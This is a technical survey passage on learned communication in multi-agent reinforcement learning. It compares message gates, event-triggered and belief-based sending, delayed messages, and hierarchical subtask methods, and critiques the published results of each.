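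In a road-junction test where its gate was kept open throughout, IC3Net succeeded 89.3 per cent of the time on the medium map, compared with 54.3 per cent for CommNet. The gate cannot explain the gap, which is probably due to IC3Net's individual rewards. IC3Net's best result in the predator game, 52.4 steps on a 20×20 grid against 76.5 for CommNet and 75.0 for agents that never communicate, is also hard to attribute to the gate alone, because IC3Net differs from CommNet in both its gate and its rewards. On the 10×10 grid, the two systems were nearly level, at 13.0 and 13.1 steps.

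So a cooperative team needs some other reason to stay silent. The main candidates differ in what the builder has to choose:

| Trigger | An agent sends when | The builder chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty per message | Sending has brought in more reward than it costs | The price |
| Budget or schedule | It has messages left, or its turn comes | The number of messages, or the timetable |
| Change since the last message | What the others last heard is out of date | How much change is enough, or a price |
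| Disagreement between beliefs | Its belief differs enough from another agent's | A threshold |

### A price or a budget

Vijay, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, added a message cost to IC3Net's gate. Their system, ECNet, trains the gates on

$$R_{env} - \lambda \sum_i \sum_j c_{ij}$$

where $c_{ij}$ is 1 if agent $i$ sends to agent $j$, and $\lambda$ is the price. $R_{env}$ is the average reward of all the agents, so a sender now gets credit for helping the others.

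One of their tests makes needless messages easy to count. Five agents choose among 20 actions for 20 steps, and one of the actions, the secret, earns 1 each time an agent picks it. Only one agent knows the secret. It needs to broadcast once, and the other four never need to send anything. The counts below appear to treat each recipient as a separate message, so a single broadcast counts as four:

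| System | Price | Messages from the agent with the secret | Messages from each other agent | Return of the other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 17.9 |
| IC3Net | 0 | 63.9 | 46.1 | 18.1 |
| ECNet, REINFORCE | 0.1 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 17.1 |
| ECNet, Gumbel-Softmax | 0.01 | 3.4 | 0.1 | 12.7 |

Agents that had no information to share still sent 46 messages each when there was no penalty for sending them. Adding a penalty cut that to zero, and the informed agent broadcast fewer than two messages on average. The agents' return fell slightly, by less than the spread between runs.

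The gate in the last row was trained with Gumbel-Softmax instead of REINFORCE. Gumbel-Softmax replaces the hard choice with a smooth approximation during training, so that backpropagation can pass through it. The resulting gradient is less noisy than REINFORCE's, but the agents performed clearly worse in this test.

Penalizing messages early in training can keep agents from learning to use them. At first the messages mean nothing, and an agent that picks actions at random earns a reward of about 1 over 20 steps. Five agents that talk constantly send 380 messages, so by the formula above, a penalty of 0.1 per message would take 38 from their total reward. Closing every gate immediately raises their reward, but once the gates are shut, the agents can't discover that messages could have earned each of them nearly 20. Vijay and colleagues avoid this by penalizing messages in only half the episodes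 and telling the agents whether the penalty applies. The agents can then learn to use messages in the episodes without a penalty. The method also lets receivers reuse the last message when no new one arrives.

A builder can't tell from the communication penalty how many messages to expect. In the table, the system with the lower penalty sent fewer messages, and Vijay and colleagues had to search for penalties that gave the level of communication they wanted. *Towards True Lossless Sparse Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) also criticizes gates in general because they are often unstable and can't keep to a budget.

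A fixed budget is easy to check. An agent allowed to send in a quarter of 80 steps can send at most 20 messages, and an auditor only has to count them. But an agent that has used up its budget can't report an emergency. A fixed schedule is even easier to check but, like the timetables in the previous section, makes an agent in trouble wait.

### Sending when something has changed

Engineers who control machines over a network have long used *event-triggered* communication, in which a machine sends data only when it has something relevant to report. In a simple version, the machine compares its current state with the last state it sent and transmits when the difference exceeds a limit. Setting that limit well usually requires an accurate model of the machines. *Toward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Event-Triggered Control* (Kesper, Trimpe and Baumann, 2023) instead lets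 the agents learn when to send.

Kesper and colleagues tested their method on three simulated two-legged walkers that carry a package together. They removed the sensors that let the walkers see each other, so each walker depends on messages for the others' positions and speeds. Each walker keeps the last message it received from each of the others, along with a timer showing the message's age. The gate's only input is the state of the package, both now and at the last update. At every step the gate decides whether to send a message, and each message incurs a fixed penalty.

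Here too, the gates tended to shut before the walkers had learned to walk. Kesper and colleagues therefore trained in stages. The walkers first practised moving, while a strong push towards randomness kept the gates from settling. The gates then began to learn, and the reward dropped before it recovered. In the last stage, the walkers explored new movements again.

In the best of ten runs, the team carried the package forward with about 55 per cent fewer messages than if every walker had sent at every step. Kesper and colleagues compared this with walkers that skipped messages at random at about the same rate, which failed to carry the package even in their best run and with no penalty for messages. The comparison slightly favours the learned gate, because the random team went through only the first training stage.

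Comparing a learned gate with a random one is a useful test because the learned gate doesn't always do better. Vijay and colleagues report that random sending saved as many messages as ETC-Net, an earlier learned event-triggered system.

The team achieved the 55 per cent saving in messages partly by changing how it did the job. Most of the time only two of the three walkers carried the load, which left less to coordinate. The saving might be much smaller if all three had to share the load. Training was also unreliable, with only about half of the agents performing comparably to the best run.

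This gate is fairly easy to examine because its inputs are physical quantities. An auditor can tilt the package in the simulator and measure the angle at which a walker sends a message. The angle is learned and may differ between walkers.

### Sending when beliefs differ

Kaman (2026), in *When to Communicate*, proposes a gate that needs no training of its own. Two agents that believe the same things have little to tell each other, so an agent should send only when its belief differs enough from the other agent's. Each agent $i$ turns its hidden state into a belief $b^i$, a set of probabilities over eight categories. It sends to agent $j$ when

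$$D_{KL}\left(b^i_{t-1} \,\|\, b^j_{t-1}\right) = \sum_k b^i_{t-1}(k)\,\log\frac{b^i_{t-1}(k)}{b^j_{t-1}(k)} > \varepsilon$$

The left-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical beliefs and grows as they differ more. The threshold $\varepsilon$ is fixed. The rest of the system is IC3Net, and the tests use the mixed predator game, in which predators earn nothing by helping each other.

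| | 10×10 grid: steps | 10×10 grid: success | 20×20 grid: steps | 20×20 grid: success | 20×20 grid: variation in message rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC3Net | 27.22 | 88.6% | 75.31 | 31% | 0.146 |
| Belief gate, ε = 0.1 | 27.67 | 86.4% | 75.49 | 28% | 0.192 |
| Belief gate, ε = 0.3 | 27.26 | 84.7% | 74.21 | 35% | 0.229 |
| Belief gate, ε = 0.5 | 28.13 | 87.4% | 73.84 | 42% | 0.171 |
| Belief gate, ε = 1.0 | 28.73 | 86.9% | 75.60 | 35% | 0.178 |

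On the smaller grid, IC3Net needed fewer steps than the belief gate at every threshold. On the larger grid, the belief gate did best at a threshold of 0.5, where it succeeded 42 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for IC3Net, and needed fewer steps. Each figure averages five training runs. The lead in success is about 2.5 standard errors and the lead in steps about 1.5, but Kaman picked the best of four thresholds using these same results, which biases the comparison in the belief gate's favour. I think this is a promising result for one threshold on one grid.

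IC3Net also performed far below its published level. Singh and colleagues reported 52.4 steps on the larger grid, but Kaman could not get below about 75, roughly the same as Singh and colleagues' silent agents. Kaman's own silent agents did worse and never succeeded. Kaman suspects that the published result depended on tuning the original paper doesn't mention. Training length may also explain the gap, since Kaman followed the paper's 1,000 rounds, while the example commands in the IC3Net code repository run for 2,000. Until someone reproduces the original result, it is hard to know whether the belief gate beats IC3Net or only a poorly trained copy of it.

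Kaman also argues that the belief gate is steadier, but the last column shows that IC3Net's message rate varied least over the whole of training. The belief gate's rate fluctuated early on before settling at about 0.38, and that early fluctuation may account for some of its variation. With 16 categories instead of eight, however, some training runs ended in almost constant communication and others in hardly any.

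In a third test, three agents spread out to cover three landmarks. The gate stayed open at every threshold, and Kaman credits the belief network itself with a gain of 12 points over IC3Net. But that gain could easily be chance. With the gate always open, the threshold has no effect and all five versions are the same system, yet their scores range from −237.5 to −218.3, a spread of 19 points.

### Is the belief gate interpretable?

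Kaman presents the rule as an interpretable replacement for a black box. The rule is short, and anyone with both beliefs can recompute the divergence and check the decision. But agent $i$ needs agent $j$'s belief to apply the rule, so agent $j$ would have to send it. This might still save bandwidth, since a belief has eight numbers and a hidden state has 128. Sending beliefs at every step and hidden states 38 per cent of the time takes about 57 numbers per step instead of 128. If the aim is to send fewer messages rather than fewer numbers, though, the agents are still sending messages at every step to decide whether to communicate.

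The eight categories have no assigned meaning either, such as "the prey is in the north" for category 3. An auditor could therefore confirm that two agents disagreed by 0.6 without knowing what they disagreed about.

It's unclear whether the categories reflect anything the agents learned. Kaman says that the policy's training signal shapes the beliefs, but as the paper describes the system, the beliefs feed only the gate, and the gate passes no gradient back. The belief network would then keep its random starting weights.

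The divergence also depends on which agent's belief comes first. Suppose there are two categories, and one agent holds the belief (0.9, 0.1) while the other holds (0.5, 0.5). The divergence is 0.37 from the confident agent to the unsure one, and 0.51 in the other direction. At a threshold of 0.5, only the unsure agent would speak, even though it knows nothing. With eight categories, either agent can have the larger divergence, depending on the two beliefs.

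Finally, the rule doesn't match the paper's description of the first step. All beliefs start out equal, so the divergence is zero and the rule keeps every agent silent. The paper says instead that all agents communicate because their beliefs are equal. One silent step out of 80 hardly affects the score, but an auditor who relied on the description would report a fault at the start of every episode.

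### Messages that arrive late

All these gates assume that a message is still true when it arrives. Wittner describes delay as important but little studied. Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Gain and Delay Cost under Cross-Timestep Delays*, take it up for messages that arrive one to five steps late. In their system the receiver decides, and it asks agent $j$ for a message only if it predicts a positive value for

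$$c_{ij} = V^g_{ij} - \lambda V^c_{ij}$$

The first term is the gain in expected return from the late message compared with no message. The second measures how differently the receiver would act if the message were up to date. The system learns to predict the combined score during centralised training, when both are available.

In one StarCraft battle, performance was worse without the second term, and also worse when its weight was too large. The reasoning of the previous section implies that the term should be left out, because a late message that is better than none is worth receiving, however much better a timely one would have been. A plausible reason the term helps is that the learned estimate of the gain is too high for stale messages, and the term corrects for that.

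Gao and colleagues also prove a limit on the return an agent can lose to delay. The limit depends on the gap $\Delta$ between how the agent acts on late messages and how it would act on timely ones, measured by the same divergence as above. But the limit is loose. It exceeds the largest possible loss once $\sqrt{\Delta/2}$ averages more than $1-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this happens for any steady gap above 0.0002.

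The experiments are stronger. Over four training runs and under the longest delays, the system won 73 per cent of games on one StarCraft map and 63 per cent on another, compared with 45 and 49 per cent for the best rival. When Gao and colleagues removed parts of the system in a navigation task, the part that mattered most was the sender's prediction of what it will observe over the next few steps, which has little to do with the gate. Each sender includes this prediction in its message, so the content is closer to the truth when it arrives. In a separate test, predicting as far ahead as the longest delay worked best, and predicting further made performance worse.

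Gao and colleagues ran one of the two competing methods designed for delays without its waiting mechanism and had to rebuild the other themselves, so both were at a disadvantage. They assume that every message eventually arrives and that requests are instantaneous. The score includes no penalty for sending messages, so anyone building a system with limited bandwidth would have to add one.

*Decoupled Delay Compensation* (2026) leaves the trained agents unchanged and puts a separate estimator in front of each one to turn late or missing messages into an estimate of the current situation. The method therefore also suits teams that have already been trained, and it covers lost messages, which Gao and colleagues do not address.

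### Language models that learn when to speak

Language models have a similar problem in group conversations, where they interrupt because they normally answer every prompt. *DiscussLLM* (2025) trains a model to produce a special silent token when it has nothing to add. It compares this with a two-part design in which a small classifier decides when to speak and calls a larger model to write the reply. The classifier is a gate, and a builder can inspect or replace it without changing the larger model.

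The most detailed recent study is *When2Speak* (Nama, Mendi and colleagues, 2026). They used language models to write 16,000 conversations between two to six people and an AI assistant, then cut them into about 217,000 examples. In each example, the model sees the last eight messages and must choose whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking is correct in only about 14 per cent of the examples, and in most of those nobody has addressed the assistant by name.

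Models trained to imitate the right answers spoke too rarely, missing about half of the moments when they should have spoken. This is unsurprising, since a model that never speaks is right 86 per cent of the time. Nama and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, with different rewards for missed moments and needless interruptions. The share of missed moments fell to between 19 and 22 per cent. A model that spoke at every turn would miss none, so this figure is meaningful only alongside the rate of needless interruptions.

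A language model generated the right answers in this dataset and was instructed to let the assistant speak one to three times per conversation. A model trained on them may partly be learning to speak that often. Another 2026 dataset, *Speak or Stay Silent* (Nama and colleagues), avoids this problem by taking its examples from real meetings, television dialogue and earnings calls, but the original conversations had no assistant.

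Neither *When2Speak* nor *DiscussLLM* trains language-model agents to message each other. In that setting, the receivers would also be learning, and the right moment to speak would depend on how they had learned to use messages. Still, the tendency to fall silent looks similar in ECNet and *When2Speak*. Silence is the easiest thing to learn first in both, because it avoids the penalty for sending a message in ECNet and is the most common right answer in *When2Speak*.

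### How a failing gate looks in the logs

A gate may be right to stay open at every step, as it is when messages carry no penalty and the agents share a goal. To test this, a builder can raise the penalty or the threshold and check whether the message rate changes. In Kaman's landmark test, the rate stayed at 1.0 for every threshold from 0.5 to 10. Logging the size of each message also helps, because CommNet's near-zero vectors would otherwise look like real communication.

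When a gate never opens, the message log is empty, so the training record is more useful for finding out why. If the message rate collapsed before the team's reward began to rise, the gate probably closed before the messages meant anything. The reward then tends to level off near that of a team that never communicates. Forcing the gate open after training won't show whether communication could have helped, because the agents never learned what to say. To find out, the builder has to train again with no penalty on messages at the start.

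A gate that opens during training can also stay shut at test time. During training, an agent draws its choice at random from the gate's probability, but at test time the builder may take the more likely option, as Vijay and colleagues do with Gumbel-Softmax. A gate that opens with probability 0.4 at every step would then send messages 40 per cent of the time in training and never at test time. The log should therefore contain the probability as well as the decision.

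Erratic gates are the easiest to miss because averages hide them. Suppose the gate is always open in two of five training runs and always shut in the other three. The average message rate is 0.4, about the same as that of a steady gate like Kaman's at its best threshold. The difference shows only in the separate rates for each run. Within a single run, the builder can replay the same situation many times to estimate the probability of sending. If that probability is close to 0.5 whatever the agent has just observed, the gate is sending almost at random, and a random gate with the same message rate should do just as well.

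## Deciding before each subtask whether to communicate

With the gates in the previous section, agents decide at every step whether to send a message. They could instead decide only between finishing one subtask and choosing the next. This requires a list of subtasks, and in the systems below a human designer writes it.

### A task graph made by hand

Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan give their two taxis a *task graph*, which lists the subtasks that each task can use. The root is the whole job of serving passengers. Its subtasks are the taxi's six high-level choices: GetB, GetG, GetR and GetY for the four stations, Put for a delivery, and Wait. GetB uses a navigation subtask and a pick-up action, and navigation uses the four moves. The designer fixes where each subtask may start and end, and the taxi learns how to carry it out.

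The designer also decides where the taxis should coordinate, here only at the root. A taxi takes the other one into account when it chooses between GetB and GetR, but ignores it while driving. This fits the problem because the first taxi needs to know that the second is fetching from Blue, but doesn't need to know each turn it makes.

The hierarchy also reduces the number of values to learn. Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan calculate that a learner that treated the two taxis as one system and chose single moves would need a table of 2.56 billion values. That count includes impossible cases, such as an empty station whose passenger has a destination. Without them, the table has 40 million values, still about 21 times the 1.87 million in their largest hierarchical system.

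### Announcing every subtask

Makar, Mahadevan and Ghavamzadeh first used such a graph for a team in *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2001). Their algorithm, Cooperative HRL (hierarchical reinforcement learning), assumes that messages are free, instantaneous and never lost. Whenever an agent chooses a subtask at the root, it broadcasts the subtask's name, so every agent knows what the others are doing when it makes its own choice.

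The first taxi values subtask $a_1$, while the second is doing $a_2$, as

$$Q(\text{root}, s, a_2, a_1) = V(a_1, s) + C(\text{root}, s, a_2, a_1)$$

$V$ is the reward the taxi expects during the subtask. $C$, the *completion value*, is the discounted reward it expects after that. Only $C$ depends on the other taxi. When a subtask ends after $N$ steps, the taxi adjusts the stored $C$ towards $\gamma^N$ times the best value now available, given what the other taxi is doing by then. The taxi needs to know the other taxi's subtask both when it starts its own subtask and when it finishes it.

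*Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan, 2004) reports two tests of the algorithm. In the first, two robots collect rubbish from two bins. They finish in far fewer steps than one robot alone, but two robots might well do that without communicating.

In the second, more informative test, four vehicles carry parts from a warehouse to four machines and bring back the finished products. Vehicles that announced their subtasks delivered clearly more than vehicles that learned separately. The separate learners improved slightly faster at first, but their output then kept fluctuating. Two of them would choose the same job, and because each station has room for only a few parts, the second vehicle could wait a long time to finish. The advantage of announcing subtasks was larger when driving and loading took longer. The announcing vehicles also beat three standard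 dispatching rules, including "first come, first served". Each result is an average of five runs.

### Paying to ask

If messages cost something, it no longer makes sense to announce every subtask. Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan's second algorithm, COM-Cooperative HRL, replaces the announcements with questions. It adds a communication level to the task graph, just below the root. A taxi that has finished a subtask goes through these steps:

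1. It compares the value of communicating, minus the message cost, with the value of not communicating.
2. If communicating is worth more, it asks the other taxi which subtask it is doing, and the other taxi replies.
3. It then chooses its next subtask from a table with a separate value for each possible reply.
4. If it did not ask, it chooses from a smaller table that ignores what the other taxi is doing.

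In symbols, the taxi asks when

$$Q(\text{root}, s, \text{Com}) - C_{msg} > Q(\text{root}, s, \text{NotCom})$$

where $C_{msg}$ is the message cost. (The papers write a plus sign here, so the cost has to enter as a negative number.)

Suppose the first taxi has just dropped off a passenger at Green and must decide whether to communicate before its next subtask. Passengers are waiting at Blue and Red, and Blue is closer. The second taxi is either delivering a passenger or already on its way to Blue.

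| First taxi's choice | $V$ | $C$ if the second is delivering | $C$ if the second is fetching from Blue | Total if delivering | Total if fetching from Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GetB | −3 | 17 | 5 | 14 | 2 |
| GetR | −5 | 15 | 15 | 10 | 10 |

Suppose that in this situation the second taxi is on its way to Blue 40 per cent of the time. Without asking, the first taxi can expect $0.6 \times 14 + 0.4 \times 2 = 9.2$ from GetB and 10 from GetR, so it goes to Red. If it asks, it can go to Blue when the reply is Put and to Red when the reply is GetB, which is worth

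$$0.6 \times 14 + 0.4 \times 10 = 12.4$$

The answer is therefore worth 2.4. The taxi should ask at a cost of 1, but not at a cost of 5.

The result depends on how uncertain the taxi is. Let $p$ be the probability that the second taxi is heading for Blue. The answer is worth $8p$ when $p$ is below one third and $4(1-p)$ above that. At a communication cost of 1, the taxi should ask only if $p$ is between 0.125 and 0.75, because outside that range it can guess well enough. The answer is never worth more than 2.67, so at a cost of 5 the taxi should never ask in this situation.

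The taxi learns the values in its two tables from experience, and they reflect how the other taxi usually behaves. It therefore does not calculate $p$ and, unlike the planning methods described earlier, needs no model of the other taxi's policy. The values also cover the rest of the job, including later chances to ask, so the taxi does not have to assume that this exchange will be its last. But if the second taxi changes its behavior, the first will keep using the old averages until it has relearned them.

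When the first taxi asks, it receives one of six names, some of which leave out a lot. "Put" does not include a destination, so the first taxi cannot tell where the second will be when it is free again. The exchange is also one-sided, so if the first taxi asks and then sets off for Blue, the second is not told. The second could finish its delivery two steps later, skip the question to avoid the penalty for communicating, and set off for Blue too. The first taxi won't find out on the way, because it can ask only between subtasks.

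Asking can even take more messages than announcing. With four agents, an announcement takes three messages, one to each of the other agents, while a question takes three requests and three replies. Agents that ask before more than half of their subtasks would therefore send more messages than if they had announced every subtask. The algorithm applies the same communication cost to the whole exchange however many agents reply.

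### How the taxis responded to the cost

When messages carried no penalty, the taxis that could ask eventually did as well as those that announced everything, and both did better than taxis that learned separately. The asking taxis took longer to reach that level. Each had 934,615 values to learn, compared with 729,815 for an announcing taxi and 135,895 for one that ignored the other taxi.

Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan then trained the taxis with message costs of 0, 1, 5 and 10. As the cost rose, the number of passengers delivered and their average waiting time approached those of taxis that never communicate. Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan conclude that the taxis learn not to communicate when the cost is high.

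This is probably right, but it is an inference, because they do not report how often the taxis asked questions at any communication cost. Taxis that asked just as often but used the replies poorly would produce the same curves. They could easily have settled this by counting the questions, since asking is a separate action in the task graph.

Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan varied the communication cost only with one passenger arriving every five steps, the busiest of their three settings and the one where coordination matters least. If passengers arrived less often, an answer would be more useful, and the taxis might keep asking at a cost that stopped them from asking in this test. They also don't state the reward for delivering a passenger, so it's hard to tell whether a cost of 10 is large.

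### When subtasks end at different times

Subtasks take different amounts of time, so agents that start together rarely finish together. Suppose one taxi needs three steps and the other eight. There are three common rules for what happens at step 3:

- *Interrupt everyone.* The second taxi stops where it is, and both choose again.
- *Wait for everyone.* The first taxi idles for five steps, and both choose at step 8.
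- *Let only the finished agent choose.* The first taxi picks a new subtask while the second carries on.

These rules come from research on a single agent doing several things at once. *Hierarchical Approaches to Concurrency, Multiagency, and Partial Observability*, by Mahadevan, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, covers both that case and teams. A single agent can easily stop its left arm when its right arm has finished, but agents in a team need messages to know when a teammate has finished.

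The differences grow with the size of the team. In another invented example, ten agents each have a 10 per cent chance of finishing their subtask at every step, so a subtask lasts ten steps on average. At least one agent finishes in 65 per cent of steps.

| Rule | What the agents must communicate | Average steps between one agent's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupt everyone | An immediate signal whenever anyone finishes, then enough to choose together | 1.5 |
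| Wait for everyone | A report from each agent when it finishes, then enough to choose together | 28 |
| Only the finished agent chooses | Nothing, or the names of the others' current subtasks | 10 |

If everyone is interrupted, the team again chooses at almost every step, and the subtasks no longer save much communication. If everyone waits, each agent is idle for about 18 of every 28 steps. Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan point out that both rules also need a central mechanism to synchronize the agents. They use the third rule in all their experiments and leave the other two for future work.

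The third rule isn't always best. Waiting makes sense if the next subtask needs the whole team, while interrupting is better if one agent learns something that changes what the others should do. Goldman and Zilberstein's planned options follow a version of the interrupting rule, since they end for everyone when any agent sends a message.

### Planning with macro-actions

Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan's taxis learn by trial and error, but the third rule also suits agents that plan ahead. In *Modeling and Planning with Macro-Actions in Decentralized POMDPs*, Amato, Konidaris and colleagues (2019) build the third rule into the Dec-POMDP. They replace each agent's single actions with options, which they call macro-actions. An agent uses only its own observations to carry out its option and decide when to end it. When the option ends, the agent receives a summary of the outcome, such as which room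 it has reached, and uses its own history of options and outcomes to choose the next option.

To calculate the value of a joint plan, the planner has to consider who finishes at each step. Let $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ be the probabilities that the two agents' current options, $m_1$ and $m_2$, end now, and let $m_1'$ and $m_2'$ be the options that would follow. The expected value of continuing is then

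$$\beta_1\beta_2 V(m_1',m_2') + \beta_1(1-\beta_2)V(m_1',m_2) + (1-\beta_1)\beta_2 V(m_1,m_2') + (1-\beta_1)(1-\beta_2)V(m_1,m_2)$$

With $\beta_1 = 0.5$ and $\beta_2 = 0.2$, both agents choose again with probability 0.1, only the first does with probability 0.4, only the second with probability 0.1, and neither with probability 0.4. The planner needs a model or simulator of the world for this, but the agents can then act without telling each other when they finish.

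The number of plans still grows quickly. With three options and three possible outcomes for each, one agent has up to 81 plans if it chooses twice and about 1.6 million if it chooses three times. But three choices might cover thirty steps, far more than it would be feasible to plan with single actions. Amato and colleagues report good plans for a four-agent meeting problem that earlier Dec-POMDP methods could not solve. The best plan built from a given set of options may still be worse than the best plan built from single actions.

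The model treats communication as one more option. In a simulated warehouse, robots find boxes and bring them to a loading area, and two robots must push together to move a large box. In some versions, the robots can also send signals. The designers leave the signals undefined, so the planner decides what they mean and when a robot should send one instead of driving or pushing. Someone reading the plan would understand "push the large box" but would have to infer what the signals mean from how the robots use them.

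Policy-gradient training can follow the same timing. Each agent updates its policy for choosing options only at the steps where it chose one, and it credits that choice with all the reward the team receives until the agent's next choice. Training then has to assign credit to fewer communication decisions. With ten-step options, ten agents make about 80 decisions in an 80-step episode instead of 800. A central critic's task is harder, however, because it must account for how far the other agents are through their options when it evaluates one agent's new choice.

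### Whether learning to communicate needs two time scales

So far, subtasks have made communication rarer, but they may also be what allows agents to learn a code at all. In *When Does Communication Learning Need Hierarchical Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ossenkopf, Jorgensen and Geihs (2019) study agents that talk first and act on what they agreed several steps later. They extend Differentiable Inter-Agent Learning, a method that uses the receiver's errors to correct the sender during training, and compare several versions of their model on the Dungeon Lever Game, which they designed for the study.

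They found that a network with memory can learn a code even when the coordinated actions come steps after the conversation. But it succeeded only when the model separated tasks with different time scales, with one part handling communication and coordination and another picking the individual actions. Dividing the work within communication also helped but was not necessary.

A hypothetical example suggests why. Suppose a message tells an agent which of two levers to pull, and only one sequence of six moves leads to each lever. An agent that picks among four moves at random reaches the right lever once in 4,096 attempts on average, so it almost never learns that the message is useful. An agent that chooses at random between "go to the left lever" and "go to the right lever" is right half the time, so it can start to earn reward from using the message almost at once.

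This supports giving agents subtasks before expecting them to communicate, but a comparison of models on one game is limited evidence that subtasks are "necessary". IC3Net and CommNet learned to use messages without subtasks, but in their tests a message could affect the receiver's next move. Ossenkopf and colleagues deliberately put several steps between a message and the move it affects.

### Readable names and the designer who supplies them

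COM-Cooperative HRL is unusually easy to audit for a learning system. A log could show that the first taxi asked, the second replied GetB, and the first chose GetR. A person defined each of these terms in advance, and an auditor can easily check the reply against the second taxi's route as long as taxis always finish the subtasks they start. The auditor can also look up the two values that led the first taxi to ask.

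More usefully, the tables also show what the first taxi would have done after a different reply. If GetR has the highest value whatever the second taxi is doing, the reply made no difference, and the first taxi was penalized for asking and gained nothing. With a neural network, the auditor would have to run the taxi again to find this out.

A taxi that knows the name of the other's subtask may still predict its behavior wrongly. Each taxi learns for itself how to carry out GetB, and a badly trained one might wander. A name can also be too broad, like Put, which covers four destinations. The designer could split Put into one subtask per destination, but this would raise the number of subtasks from six to nine and the number of pairs the two taxis have to learn about from 36 to 81. In the factory, each vehicle chooses from eight subtasks, so the value of each choice already depends on which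 of 512 combinations of subtasks the other three are doing.

The larger drawback is that the designer has to know in advance where coordination matters. Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan acknowledge that agents will perform worse if they need to coordinate inside a subtask that the designer treated as private. They give the example of ten robots trying to leave a small room at the same time. If the robots share only the names of their subtasks, each knows that the others are leaving, but not who goes through the door first.

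In the factory, they tested this by letting the vehicles coordinate on navigation as well. The vehicles learned considerably more slowly and performed no better, partly because traffic there runs in one direction and they seldom get in each other's way. The designer's first choice was right here, but confirming it took a second training run, and the result might have been the opposite in a factory with two-way traffic.

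The agents also have to share the same graph. Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan give every agent an identical one and leave mixed teams to future work. If a taxi from another maker replied that its subtask was "serve the north side", the first taxi's table would have no row for that reply, even though a person would understand it.

Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan call for methods that find the subtasks automatically. Agents can learn their own options, but these learned options have no names. *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies*, a 2025 paper, reduces the designer's work in another way. Its agents learn policies at several levels and send messages along the hierarchy, without necessarily needing a predefined graph. The hierarchy organises who guides whom, but an auditor would still need to find out what one agent is asking another to do in each message.

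## Learning the options and the broadcast rule together

In *Option-Critic in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, Chakravorty, Ward and colleagues (2019) set out to replace the designer's task graph with options that the agents learn from experience. In their system, Distributed Option Critic (DOC), each agent simultaneously learns what its options do, when they end and when to broadcast. DOC extends the option-critic method, which Bacon, Harb and Precup designed for a single agent.

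### How one agent learns its options

The agent in Bacon and colleagues' method starts with a fixed number of options. Each has an internal policy and a termination rule with adjustable weights, which the agent trains alongside a critic. Suppose the agent is following option $\omega$ and arrives in state $s'$. The value of arriving there is

$$U(\omega,s') = (1-\beta_\omega(s'))\,Q(s',\omega) + \beta_\omega(s')\,V(s')$$

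Here $\beta_\omega(s')$ is the probability that the option ends, $Q(s',\omega)$ is the value of continuing it, and $V(s')$ is the value of choosing again.

Take a taxi that is driving to Blue and sees that the passenger has gone. In this invented example, carrying on is worth 1, choosing again is worth 8, and the option ends here with probability 0.2. The value of arriving is then $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 8 = 2.4$. If the option ended with probability 0.5, the value would be 4.5. The value changes smoothly with the probability, so training has a slope to follow:

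$$\vartheta \leftarrow \vartheta - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \beta_\omega(s')}{\partial \vartheta}\,\big(Q(s',\omega) - V(s')\big)$$

where $\vartheta$ stands for the weights of the termination rule and $\alpha$ for the size of the adjustment. When carrying on is worth less than choosing again, the last bracket is negative and the option becomes more likely to end in that state. If $V$ is the value of the best available option, however, the bracket can never be positive. Training can then only push options towards ending sooner, which is one way they can shrink to a single step.

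The internal policy learns by a policy gradient:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{\partial \log \pi_\omega(a \mid s)}{\partial \theta}\,Q_U(s,\omega,a)$$

$Q_U$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ while following the option. Every option learns from the reward for the whole task, so the designer doesn't have to supply subgoals or extra rewards. The critic learns faster than the options, so its estimates can keep up as the options change.

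Bacon and colleagues tested the method in a grid of four rooms where each move failed one time in three. After 1,000 episodes, they moved the goal from a doorway to a random place in one of the rooms. Over 350 runs, the agent with options learned the original task about as quickly as two agents that chose single actions, and on average it recovered faster after the goal moved.

That agent could see the whole state. An agent in a team usually can't, so it doesn't know which $s'$ it should be evaluating.

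### A coordinator who knows only what everyone knows

Chakravorty and colleagues deal with this through the *common information approach*, a method from control theory. They imagine a coordinator who receives every broadcast and knows which options the agents are following, but sees nothing that is private to one agent. From this record the coordinator calculates the *common belief*, a probability for each possible joint state of the team:

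$$b_t(s) = P(s_t = s \mid \tilde{o}_{1:t-1},\, \omega_{1:t-1})$$

The symbol $\tilde{o}$ stands for what the agents have broadcast, with a blank for each agent that stayed silent, and $\omega$ stands for the options they have followed. The coordinator chooses an option for each agent using only the common belief. Each agent then picks its actions within that option using its private observations.

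Chakravorty and colleagues prove that the coordinator can choose the best options using only the common belief, regardless of the history that led to it. The team's problem therefore becomes that of a single decision-maker who sees only part of the environment, so standard planning methods apply.

In principle nobody has to build the coordinator, because all the agents share the same record. Each can calculate the same belief and make the same choice, provided they break ties and randomize in the same way. But the record has to include every agent's current option, and when an agent's option ends depends on what that agent sees. The others can't calculate this, so they need a message each time an option changes. The broadcast penalty doesn't cover these messages, so a team that changed options often could send many of them without raising its broadcast count.

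Each option has its own gate for broadcasting. While an agent follows option $\omega$, it broadcasts with probability $\pi^b_\omega(1 \mid o)$, where $o$ is its observation. The same agent could therefore stay quiet about an empty corner while searching a room, but report any change while waiting beside a switch. Unlike Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan's taxis, it can communicate in the middle of an option, and doing so doesn't end the option.

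An agent that broadcasts sends its whole observation. The agents don't have to invent a code, so anyone who understands the observations can read the messages. It is still hard to interpret an agent's option, which has only a number, or to tell why the agent broadcasts at one step but not another.

### What the others learn from silence

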